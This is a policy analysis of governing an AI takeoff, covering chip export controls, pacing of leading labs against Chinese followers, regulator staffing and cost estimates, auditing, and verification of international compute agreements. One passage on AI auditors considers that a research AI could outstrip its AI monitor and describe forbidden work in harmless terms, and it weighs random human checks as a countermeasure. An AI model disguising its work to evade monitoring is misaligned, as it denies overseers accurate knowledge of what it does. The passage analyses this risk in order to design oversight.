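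A longer interval between releases increases a developer's average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot's models are four months behind the leader when they come out. With a release every six months, the lag rises from four months to ten before the next one, averaging seven. With a release every twelve months, it rises from four to sixteen, averaging ten. On the twelve-month schedule, Moonshot would release one or two major models in an 18-month takeoff instead of three.

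Z.AI has had trouble with both chips and distillation. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of Reuters' sources says the release has been delayed partly by better American safeguards against distillation, and that the new rule could push it into 2027. Distillation safeguards don't require licences or inspections of foreign data centres, so they are a comparatively easy way to slow followers.

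These reports rest on unnamed sources, and the forecast for Moonshot assumes that it will lose all foreign compute, which the rule may not cause. Z.AI is already adapting. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters but, by the company's account, matches models three or four times as large. A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to make models more efficient, and once one of them publishes such a model, every other follower can study it.

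### Whether restraint would let China win

The most common political objection to pacing is that it would bind American companies while Chinese ones kept going. On this view, China would then catch up, and an authoritarian government would control the most powerful AI with no American safeguards. The objection applies especially to a rule that covers only three American companies, and it gets stronger the longer takeoff lasts.

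One reply is that a slower leader leaves followers less to copy. This holds only while China is behind, because a developer that has caught up no longer needs to copy anyone. Z.AI's delay supports the reply, since safeguards against distillation would hardly matter to a company that did not depend on American models.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues more broadly that a few months' lead in research is "functionally illusory" if China can steal or distil American models, and that pacing would give companies time to improve their security. Pacing might also delay companies less than expected, because accidents already slow them down. OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A company in less of a hurry would presumably have fewer setbacks, but these examples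 don't show that pacing would have prevented them.

Parrack's main argument is that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI's figures suggest a ratio nearer seven, which would not change the argument much. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally good. This fits the assumption that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87.

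Under the same assumption, the table shows how strict a cap the United States could accept. It gives the American company's pace relative to the Chinese company's if the Chinese company uses half its compute for capability research, first with Parrack's ratio and then in two less favourable cases.

| Share of American company's compute used for capability research | Parrack's ratio | Chinese company doubles its compute | China pools all its compute |
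|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no cap) | 1.9 times as fast | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 19% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 15% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With Parrack's ratio, a 15 percent cap leaves the two companies at about the same pace, so the American company would keep its lead. A 5 percent cap would make the American company slower than the other, and it would lose a six-month lead in about 15 months. Parrack's argument therefore supports moderate pacing much better than the strictest proposals.

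Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. At the end of 2025, all of China's chips together had about as much computing power as OpenAI used, so a single national project would remove nearly all of the American company's advantage. The last column of the table assumes such a project. Pooling would be difficult because it would mean taking chips from Chinese companies that use them to serve customers, but a government that believed takeoff had begun might do it anyway.

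Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. China would have room for more chips. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there and 56 gigawatts in the United States, a much smaller gap than in AI compute. If smuggling, foreign rentals or Chinese factories doubled a Chinese company's supply, an American rival under a 15 percent cap would progress at about 0.7 times the Chinese company's pace. American pacing thus depends partly on rules that bind data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, even though the cap covers only a few companies at home.

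Third, the United States could lose its lead by accident. Regulators might underestimate a Chinese developer that kept its best model secret. If an American company fell six months behind and then lifted its cap, it would need about seven months to catch up at 1.9 times its rival's pace. That delay would be tolerable in a slow takeoff but too long in a fast one. Even seven months is optimistic, because the Chinese company would by then have better AI helping with its research.

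Parrack adds that the United States' larger supply of chips would still be useful if the two countries' AI remained equally capable. If China put half its compute into research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI, which it could use to defend networks or run more AI workers. If three American companies each matched China's research compute, it would have 15 times as much left. Having more compute for defence may work well in cybersecurity, but it does little against an AI that its own developer cannot control.

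### What compute rules can still do in a slow takeoff

If takeoff lasts years, compute rules are unlikely to keep a capability from spreading, but they can delay it. CNAS estimated in 2024 that by 2027 a developer without access to new chips would pay about ten times as much for the same training, if export controls worked as well as possible. At the rate of algorithmic progress CNAS gives, better algorithms would offset that extra cost in about 2.4 years, which fits its conclusion that such developers would trail the frontier by two to three years. The estimate assumes that Chinese developers neither rent chips nor distil other models, but they have done both.

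A delay also gives governments warning. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users. The length of this period depends on the quickest route by which those users can get the capability.

| Route to the capability | Time after the leader | What could lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the model | Possibly almost none | Better security at the leading companies |
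| Downloading an equivalent model | 6 to 7 months, going by cybersecurity | Tests before publication, safeguards against distillation |
| Training one for $100 million | 1.7 years | Controls on chip sales and rentals |
| Training one for $10 million | 3.3 years | The same controls, though small runs are harder to find |

Chip controls alone cannot give the world 3.3 years of warning if an equivalent model can be downloaded after seven months. They may help indirectly, because the companies that publish the best open-weight models also need chips. If Moonshot and Z.AI each took six months longer to reach a capability, and no other developer published first, the warning would grow from about seven months to about thirteen.

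Governments can use the time before other developers catch up only if they learn what the leading developer has found. A compute rule can require the largest developers to test their models and report dangerous results. Even in a slow takeoff, only a few companies would need to cooperate. Software companies could then use the leading developer's model to find and repair flaws before weaker models could exploit them. If a capability appeared in January and an open-weight model had it in August, software companies would have seven months to make repairs.

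This kind of defence depends on a gap between the leaders and everyone else. Chip controls help preserve that gap, while a cap on the leaders alone narrows it. The gap protects people less in fields where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design. For biological weapons, they suggest also using the time the gap provides to control laboratory equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone with a dangerous model would still lack the materials.

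## Costing the supervision of many firms

A rule that covers more developers works only if the regulator has enough staff to enforce it. American controls on rented compute apply to data centres around the world, but the head of BIS told Congress in July that the agency had 25 enforcement officials abroad (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). How many more staff a wider rule needs depends on which parts of the regulator's work grow with the number of developers.

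### What a regulator's work consists of

A regulator's yearly cost is roughly

C = F + aD + bM + cI + dS + eL

F is the fixed cost, which includes the lawyers, secure computers, managers and basic set of safety tests that a regulator needs whether it supervises three companies or eighty. D, M, I, S and L are the numbers of developers, new models, incidents, sites and licence applications, and the matching lowercase letter is the cost of handling one of each.

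| Unit of work | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Registering developers and reading their filings | The number of developers |
| Assessing models | The number of new models above the threshold |
| Investigating incidents | The number of models, how widely people use them, and how broadly the law defines an incident |
| Inspecting sites | The number of data centres |
| Deciding licences | The number of shipments and customers |

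Filings are the cheapest part of supervision. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that each large developer normally sends the state a risk summary every three months, so five developers would send 20 a year and eighty would send 320. An incident report is also quick to read, but finding out what happened can take weeks. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws do not specify what investigation follows a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

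Assessing models takes more people. Suppose four evaluators need six weeks for each model and work 44 weeks a year. Three new models a month, about the pace that Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies for the EU's threshold, would keep 20 evaluators busy. Their moving threshold would cover about 15 new models a year and require only about eight evaluators. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that governments that underestimate the number of models may build too little capacity. The real workload could be smaller than forecast, because the EU doesn't regulate models available only in China, or larger, because companies that modify a model may also have duties.

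If one company completed twenty large runs in three months during a fast takeoff, assessing each run separately would take 37 evaluators, nearly twice as many as the whole industry needs in the example above. A regulator preparing for a fast takeoff should therefore hire people to follow a company's work continuously rather than start a new assessment for every model.

### Staff and budgets in 2026

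The European Commission's AI Office employed over 140 people by mid-2026, including more than 40 in its safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people in August, and that about 40 more posts were expected in 2027. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them.

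Twelve developers were known to have models above the EU's threshold in mid-2025, so dividing those 71 people evenly would give each developer about six. If the two units grew to 111 people and the number of developers reached 60, the rough upper estimate for the end of 2028, each developer would get fewer than two. Both figures overstate the staff available, because the same people also deal with smaller general-purpose models and many of the products built on them.

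*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Hiring them could be difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. It put the office's budget at €46.5 million, compared with £100 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

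BIS is larger but has a much wider job. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal year 2026, and it has asked for $450 million for 2027 (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). According to Kessler's testimony, the enforcement unit has $122 million and 299 positions. The request would raise this to $301 million and 669 positions, with 65 officials abroad instead of 25. Kessler was asking for money and so had an incentive to describe the agency's resources as "spread too thin", but its workload supports the description.

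The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 checks on how foreign buyers were using controlled goods, in 73 countries. Officers stationed abroad made about 88 percent of them, or roughly 1,620. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that there were 12 such officers in June 2025. That is about 135 checks per officer, or about three every working week. Only 54 of the checks took place before the goods were shipped.

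Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* adds that a single officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. That region includes four of the five countries for which BIS introduced new chip licences in November. According to a federal indictment, three people conspired to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through the same region.

BIS decided about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, for all controlled goods, not only chips, compared with nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023. The average decision took 62 days, up from 38. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, blames the agency's current leadership and notes that the Commerce Department has lost roughly a fifth of its staff. But BIS reports an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the slowdown came before that leadership took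 over.

California has no dedicated AI regulator, as Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) points out. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries, the Department of Technology advises on definitions, the attorney general seeks penalties, and the Government Operations Agency is setting up a system of private auditors. The California Senate Budget Committee lists $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the Office of Emergency Services in 2026–27. Those totals don't show how many people read AI filings, because the office also handles earthquakes, homeland security and public safety communications, and most of its money is federal.

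### What California has learned from SB 53

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, explains SB 53 as a response to two risks. Acting too early could lock in bad policy, while waiting could expose people to serious harm. The law therefore leaves it to companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and relies on government bodies to check their claims.

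So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the Carnegie report, which is much friendlier to SB 53, also finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. It adds that the state will have to respond to AI that fully automates AI research.

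Implementing the statute has also required decisions that it left open, such as how detailed a company's safety framework must be and which incident reports to look at first. A state can settle these questions for five companies by talking to each one, but for eighty it would need written standards to keep its reviewers from treating similar companies differently.

The Carnegie report's list of contributors suggests that few people can do this work. One writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

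### Three companies or eighty developers

An example with invented costs shows how the number of developers affects a regulator's budget. One regulator puts ten auditors inside each of three companies. Another assigns two reviewers to each of eighty developers and visits two data centres per developer once a year. Each employee costs $300,000 a year, including overheads. Each visit takes three inspectors two weeks, including preparation and a report, and costs $15,000 in travel.

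| | Three companies | Eighty developers |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors or reviewers | 30 people, $9 million | 160 people, $48 million |
| Site visits | None, since auditors are already inside | 22 people, $9 million |
| Fixed costs | $6 million | $6 million |
| Total per year | $15 million | $63 million |
| People per developer | 10 | 2.3 |

Supervising eighty developers would cost about four times as much per year as supervising three, and each developer would get less than a quarter of the attention. The difference in total cost is larger because a slower takeoff requires longer supervision. Supervising three companies through a three-month takeoff would cost under $4 million, while supervising eighty developers through a five-year takeoff would cost $315 million.

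Even the larger sum is tiny compared with what the industry spends. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for compute in 2026, or $63 million every eleven hours. Governments could easily afford the wider regime, but they would find it much harder to hire 182 people who understand frontier AI and will accept a government salary. A regulator that started hiring at the beginning of a three-month takeoff would probably not finish before the takeoff ended.

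If the budget stayed at $15 million, the $9 million left after fixed costs would still pay for 30 people, however many developers they had to supervise.

| Developers covered | People per developer | Working days per developer in a year | Working days in a three-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2,200 | 550 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 550 | 138 |
| 23 | 1.3 | 287 | 72 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 83 | 21 |

Twenty-one days is enough time to read a company's documents and interview some of its staff, but far too little to check how it uses hundreds of thousands of chips. METR's small team needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study one question. With eighty developers, site visits alone would use up the entire $9 million, leaving no staff to read the filings.

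A regulator with few inspectors can rely more on penalties. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If breaking a rule saves a company €10 million and the regulator has a one in ten chance of catching it, the fine has to exceed €100 million to make cheating unprofitable. The EU can impose a fine that large only on companies with more than about €3.3 billion in turnover. A developer with €500 million in turnover would risk at most €15 million.

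Penalties are also slow. Christoph considers the EU's Digital Services Act the closest precedent, and none of the early cases under that law led to a fine in its first year. In a fast takeoff, the AI Office's power to demand information would be much more useful than penalties, if the office had enough staff to read the answers.

### What developers pay

Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what SB 53 or the EU's rules cost a frontier developer, and many people who argue about the burden have a stake in it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of approval before release, which leaves companies room to experiment. The foundation, which favours free markets, gives a reason to expect low costs but does not measure them.

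The better evidence comes from exporters, who want licences faster. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years. In its survey of companies that do business with China, 56 percent said comparable licences used to take one to three months. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* also found waits far longer than the official average. Its sample leans towards semiconductor exports, which makes it less representative of exporters in general but more relevant to compute rules. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports an average of 76 days for chip licences in the first half of 2025, based on the industry association's own data.

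Waiting can easily cost more than paperwork. At November's rental price of $7.19 an hour, the owner of a B300 chip loses about $10,700 in rent if it sits unused for 62 days, or nearly $11 million for a shipment of 1,000 chips. A buyer who expects the delay can apply earlier and lose much less, so an unpredictable wait costs more than a long but reliable one.

Developers' other costs are mainly staff. Suppose each developer needs six employees for filings and risk assessments, plus half of another employee's time for every auditor or reviewer. At $300,000 per employee, each of the three companies would pay $3.3 million a year and each of the eighty developers $2.1 million. The eighty together would pay $168 million, more than twice the regulator's $63 million.

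### Tiers, cloud providers and chip sellers

The simplest way to save staff is to supervise large developers more closely than small ones. If the five leaders had ten auditors each and the other 75 developers shared 15 reviewers, the regulator would need 65 people instead of 160. The leaders would also get five times as much attention as under the equal split.

The weakness is that nobody would be watching the lower tier closely if a dangerous developer appeared there. With one reviewer for every five developers, each developer would get about 44 days of a reviewer's time a year. An efficient newcomer could go from harmless to dangerous between two annual reviews, particularly if it had learned the leaders' methods. A few of the 15 reviewers should therefore only look for developers that belong in the upper tier, using chip purchases, hiring and test scores.

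The EU also sorts companies by how cooperative they are. Developers that have signed its code of practice can expect fewer requests for information than those that have not. Meta had not signed when Christoph wrote in May 2026. This approach saves work and rewards cooperation, but a company that signs can still have the most dangerous model.

Regulators can also supervise developers through the companies that supply their compute. Since five companies own most of the world's AI compute, a regulator could learn who was renting large clusters from five sets of records instead of eighty. The suppliers would do much of the work, and the regulator would find out about developers that had never registered.

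Supervision through compute suppliers is a good way to find developers, but it works poorly for judging what they are doing. A cloud provider can count a customer's chips and hours, but it cannot tell safety research from capability research without reading the customer's code. It also earns money from the customer it is supposed to report on, and some providers have invested in the developers that rent from them. Google and Meta train models on chips they own, so they would be reporting on themselves.

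The American rule on rented compute applies only to exporters with "knowledge" of a restricted customer, which gives careless sellers a reason not to ask whether a customer is restricted. Morrison Foerster tells operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves such customers from the rest, because connected data centres count towards one threshold. This is ordinary legal advice, but it means inspectors must understand how sites are connected as well as what is in them.

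The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS now has to process the resulting licences with its existing staff. Applicants wait 62 days on average, about two thirds of a three-month takeoff.

### Private auditors and AI auditors

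California hopes private auditors will provide much of the expertise it lacks. Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One lets the state approve independent organisations that assess AI for safety, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Moses explains that an audit under the first law serves only as relevant evidence if someone later sues the company, and that the registry becomes mandatory for auditors only in 2029. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets a 1 May 2027 deadline for publishing the criteria that safety assessors must meet, and asks officials to study whether large developers should have to host them permanently. In November, the Governor of California released recommendations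 for mandatory outside oversight. In December, Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that a bill called the Assure Act would put outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more firms.

Using audit firms could save the public a lot of money. If ten audit firms supervised the eighty developers and the state assigned two officials to each audit firm, the state would need 20 officials instead of 160. Developers would pay for the rest of the supervision through audit fees, so society would save little overall, but private firms can offer higher salaries and hire faster than a government.

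They would still be hiring from the same small group of people. Christoph thinks qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, which gives auditors who want more business a reason to be lenient. California could reduce the problem by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

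A fast takeoff might end before the new system exists. If takeoff began in January 2027 and lasted three months, it would be over before California had to publish its criteria. In that case, the state would do better to hire experienced evaluators such as METR directly to assess the three leading companies, under a contract that let officials read whatever the companies removed from the public version.

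AI could do much of the reading. Suppose each developer's chips run 100,000 jobs every two weeks and an AI auditor checks the description of every one. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of them and a person needs 15 minutes to clear each false alarm, each developer creates 250 hours of work every two weeks, enough for about three people. Supervising three developers would take about nine people, which is manageable. Supervising eighty would take 250, more than the 160 reviewers in the earlier example. A less sensitive auditor with a tenth as many false alarms would reduce that to 25 people, but it would miss more real violations.

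If the same AI audits all eighty developers, a trick that fools it at one company will probably work at the others, which is less of a risk with human teams. The best available auditor may also be a model made by one of the companies it audits. In a fast takeoff, the AI doing the research could become much more capable than the AI checking it, and might learn to describe forbidden work in harmless terms.

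Random checks by people would help against this. If inspectors picked 200 of a company's chip-hours at random every two weeks and examined what the chips had been doing, the sample would almost certainly include a secret project using 5 percent of the company's compute, and would have an 87 percent chance of including one that used 1 percent. At 15 minutes per check, the work would take about two inspectors for three companies and 50 for eighty. The inspectors would still have to recognise the project from the chip-hours they examined.

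## Verifying an agreement among states

A government can order a company on its own territory to open its records, but it cannot order a rival government to do so. An agreement between rivals therefore depends on verification, the methods members use to check that the others are keeping their promises. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that recent rules in the EU, the United States and China have AI developers report on themselves, and warns that such reports cannot replace outside checks.

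### Declared and undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that members use their declared compute as promised, and that nobody is using large amounts of undeclared compute.

| Task | What inspectors must confirm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declared compute | Developers trained their models as they reported | Checking the data, code and FLOP behind a large model |
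| Declared compute | The models meet the agreed rules | Checking the results of a test for help with biological weapons |
| Undeclared compute | Known data centres did no large jobs beyond those they reported | Comparing a site's declared jobs with all the work its chips did |
| Undeclared compute | Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips | Searching for clusters missing from a state's list |

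The third check must be very accurate if the agreement sets a low limit. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 100,000 H100 chips perform about 10^26 operations in a month. If the declared jobs account for 99 percent of this work, the remaining 1 percent is 10^24 operations, enough for the largest training run that one proposed treaty would allow.

The fourth check depends on how widely a state scatters its chips. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would draw over 125 megawatts before cooling. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent way to follow such sites, because public information about them is often incomplete. A site with 1,000 chips would draw little more than a megawatt and could look like an ordinary office building or warehouse from above.

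Inspectors can probably ignore phones and laptops for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run on widely separated machines reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

### Six layers of verification

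Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could verify compliance alone if states built it fully, and together they would make up for one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it works | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Each chip logs what it runs, for confidential analysis | Chip designs that rivals can trust, and perhaps replacements for insecure chips |
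| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Trustworthy taps, methods of analysis, and small clusters that both sides have secured |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters show how hard the chips worked, and inspectors rerun some declared jobs | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better models of power use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Protection from their own government |
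| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Access to the right people |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Little that large states lack |

The last three layers could start with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Taps and sensors can be added to chips already installed, so they are more useful in the near term than features built into new chips.

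Suppose the operator of a data centre promises to use it only to run finished models for customers. A tap records what enters and leaves each rack of chips, and an inspector picks one answer in every thousand at random. A separate computer then reruns the declared model on the same input and should produce the same answer. If the operator has run 1,000 forbidden computations, the inspector has a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. With 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent.

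The separate computer needs a copy of the model, which the model's owner will not want to give a rival. To address this, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that data centres install special-purpose verification hardware and that the members build another data centre that all of them have inspected and trust. This shared data centre could analyse confidential evidence without revealing it to either side.

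Whistleblowers and interviews, the two layers of verification that rely on people, need time to work. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 1 percent chance per year of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 87 percent over a year but only 39 percent over three months. A state that expected a fast takeoff would therefore have less reason to fear exposure by its own staff.

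Estimates differ on how soon the technical layers could be ready. Harack and colleagues think states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan assumes the layers will take one to two years. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many small sites and that the agreement covers secret military uses. A simpler agreement could start sooner, but one to two years leaves little time for rivals to test the equipment by attacking it and to repair the faults they find.

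### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) is the stricter of two detailed treaty designs. Its goal is to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that every other state could join.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more compute than the cap allows. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a run at the cap would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

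Members would also have to move AI chips into monitored data centres. No unmonitored site could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a site with 16 of them performs 1.6 × 10^16 and would take 6.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years, to reach the upper threshold of 10^24 operations. It could pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in about a week, so the limit on chips does little to enforce the approval rule.

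Small sites could also work together. A thousand of them, linked over the internet without loss of efficiency, would reach the cap in about 17 hours. Such links lose efficiency today, but inspectors would still have to look for groups of small sites as well as individual large sites.

A low cap therefore brings many more parties under the agreement. A cap near today's largest runs applies to a few companies with huge data centres, while a cap of 10^24 applies to any university, hospital or business in the world that could afford 17 H100s. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so verifying the MIRI agreement would require a much finer search than those layers provide.

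An agreement would have to cover even more actors as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then a year from now five chips can do what takes 16 today, and after three years one chip is enough. Scher and colleagues warn that inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. A single discovery could have the same effect as several years of gradual progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold.

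For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Limits on chips alone would not stop this research. Barnett, who also helped write the agreement, had found that many important ideas take little compute to test. A ban on research is harder to verify than a cap on training, since a researcher can work out an idea on paper. Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Still, the ban would restrict scientific speech, and governments could abuse a register of researchers.

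One reader of the proposal argued that a limit of 16 chips is too strict and that 64 would be safe. The largest known training run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and caused no catastrophe. At 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 16 chips would need about 2,000 years to repeat it. 64 chips would take about 50 years even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, and they would have too little memory to train a frontier model.

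An author of the agreement replied that the two sides disagree mainly about the cap. The reader wanted to prevent runs like today's largest, while the agreement bans runs 500 times smaller. The author also assumed less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed and would let 64 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in six months.

The reader's limit would be reasonable if today's frontier models were safe and algorithms stopped improving after a tenfold gain. At the recent rate of threefold a year, that gain would take about 25 months. A limit of 16 chips is therefore easier to justify if the agreement has to last decades, but a halt of a year or two could probably allow 64, which would exempt many small laboratories.

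### AI 2040

The other design lets AI development continue under joint supervision. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action for governments, called Plan A. In its scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate nearly all the existing ones. They then move the chips into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. After a pause, companies resume training under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together. Developers have to publish their algorithms but not their models' parameters, and from 2030 they cannot release new open-weight models.

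The plan relies on more compute for progress and tries to slow the improvement of algorithms, so members keep building data centres. A secret project can copy a better algorithm but not a data centre. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the world's AI compute is in large sites that states could declare. They estimate that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre.

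The agreement in Plan A would also increase the number of capable developers. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. No single company could pull far ahead under the agreement, but inspectors would have more companies to watch than in a three-month takeoff.

### How many chips could stay hidden

Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some writing to the plan, says that the two governments could track 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is still a large number of chips.

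| World supply of AI compute, in H100 equivalents | 1.5 percent of it |
|---|---|
| 16 million in operation at the end of 2025 | 240,000 |
| 20 million sold by the end of 2025 | 300,000 |
| 200 million at the start of 2029 in the scenario | 3 million |

At 40 percent of their rated speed, 300,000 H100s could perform about 10^27 operations in 100 days, twice as many as it took to train Grok 4. Three million H100s would be more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

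According to the plan's analysis of covert projects, China could, with a year's preparation, divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The figure of 98.5 percent tracked leaves 1.5 percent untracked, which is near the pessimistic end of that range. One branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000 hidden chips, or 0.25 percent of the 2029 supply.

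Past smuggling suggests that even the pessimistic end could be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or 3.3 percent of all the chips sold by then. Smuggling is an imperfect comparison, because smuggled chips in a large Chinese data centre might still end up on China's declared list, and under an agreement both governments would help with the search. But a government trying to hide chips for a secret programme would have far more resources than a smuggler.

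The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, mainly because it would have so little compute. This estimate depends on takeoff speed. For a rough calculation, suppose three open projects share half of the 200 million chips, about 33 million each, and research speed grows with the square root of compute. A covert project with 500,000 chips would then work about one eighth as fast as each open one.

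| How long takeoff would last with 33 million chips | With 500,000 hidden chips | With 3 million hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 years | 10 months |
| 18 months | 12 years | 5 years |
| 60 months | 41 years | 17 years |

The calculation assumes the covert project starts with equally good AI and ignores chips added later. It gives more than a decade, as the project does, for an 18-month takeoff with 500,000 hidden chips, but only ten months for a 3-month takeoff with 3 million. So undeclared compute that is tolerable in a slow takeoff could defeat the agreement within a year in a fast one.

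### Objections to Plan A

Governments may break an agreement even when others know where the chips are. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI 2040 scenario assumes the political change it needs. Friedman notes that the scenario's own authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and, if it does happen, about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

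If that second risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, and the agreement would have a 9 percent chance of failing within 18 months and a 28 percent chance within five years. An agreement that only had to last through a short takeoff would probably survive, if governments signed it in time.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls the plan half a deal because it makes compute visible but provides no procedures for making decisions. If inspectors found a dangerous experiment in an American data centre, the two governments would still have to agree whether to stop it, so a treaty also needs a rule for what happens when they disagree.

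Small, efficient projects might escape verification. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that publishing algorithms would then spread the danger to everyone. The commenter wants governments to restrict what researchers can tell one another.

The project answers that Plan A already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that limiting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another commenter points out a problem with secrecy: if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other's knowledge.

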